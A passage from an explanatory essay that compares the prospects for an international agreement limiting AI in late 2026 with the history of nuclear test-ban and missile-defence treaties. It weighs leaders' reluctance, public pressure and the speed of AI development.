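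Burnham clearly wants an agreement now, and Xi has said that AI must develop under human control. Trump has resisted limits, and the Associated Press reports that he called efforts to impose them part of a "conspiracy". In terms of leaders' desire for an agreement, AI in late 2026 looks more like nuclear winter in Reagan's Washington than like the test ban in 1963. But leaders change their minds, and sometimes they leave office. Kosygin angrily rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, and his government agreed to negotiate on them the following year.

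Public pressure can help, though not always in the way campaigners hope. Von Hippel recalls that a frightened American public supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and that Reagan, taken aback, responded first with the Strategic Defense Initiative. In July 1986 the House of Representatives voted to join Gorbachev's halt to testing, but American tests went on until 1992. A president under similar pressure over AI might also prefer a large technical programme to a limit.

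Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals had the best chance when a new technology was spectacularly disruptive and world politics seemed to be in crisis. AI arguably meets the first condition already. The plans of 1946 came right after a world war that had shown everyone the consequences of failure, and it would be perverse to hope for a similar catastrophe.

### Speed

Nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the 1963 test ban treaty, and eight between the breakfast at Udaipur and the ABM Treaty. The extinction statement was three and a half years old in December 2026, so by that standard the AI warnings have not failed. At the same point after Castle Bravo, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all still testing nuclear weapons, and at the same point after Udaipur, Kosygin had just told the Americans that missile defence was moral.

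Governments may not have eight or nine years to negotiate limits on AI. The hydrogen bombs they were testing in 1963 were improved versions of those they had tested in 1954, so an argument about fallout that was sound in 1954 was still sound in 1963. AI companies replace their best models within months, and Britain's AI Security Institute believes that the use of AI to build the next models is speeding this up. A treaty that took eight years to negotiate could easily limit something that no longer mattered. Hatz remarks that even the most relevant historical analogy might change faster than researchers can study it.

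The speed of AI development also makes a lead less valuable. The Americans had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and could at least debate what to do with it. Amodei estimates that American AI companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, examined how Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime bomb project. He concluded that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos and that rivals would be close behind, so developers should not put off safety research until just before they achieve powerful AI.

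Rapid progress does help people who want officials to act, because evidence arrives sooner. Nuclear winter could never be observed without a war, and interest in it had faded within about five years. Testers can examine each new generation of AI models, and their results can change minds in government quickly, as they seem to have done in London. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign his compact in November 2027. If the companies keep to their recent pace, the models it applies to will be several generations beyond the ones his institute has just warned him about.
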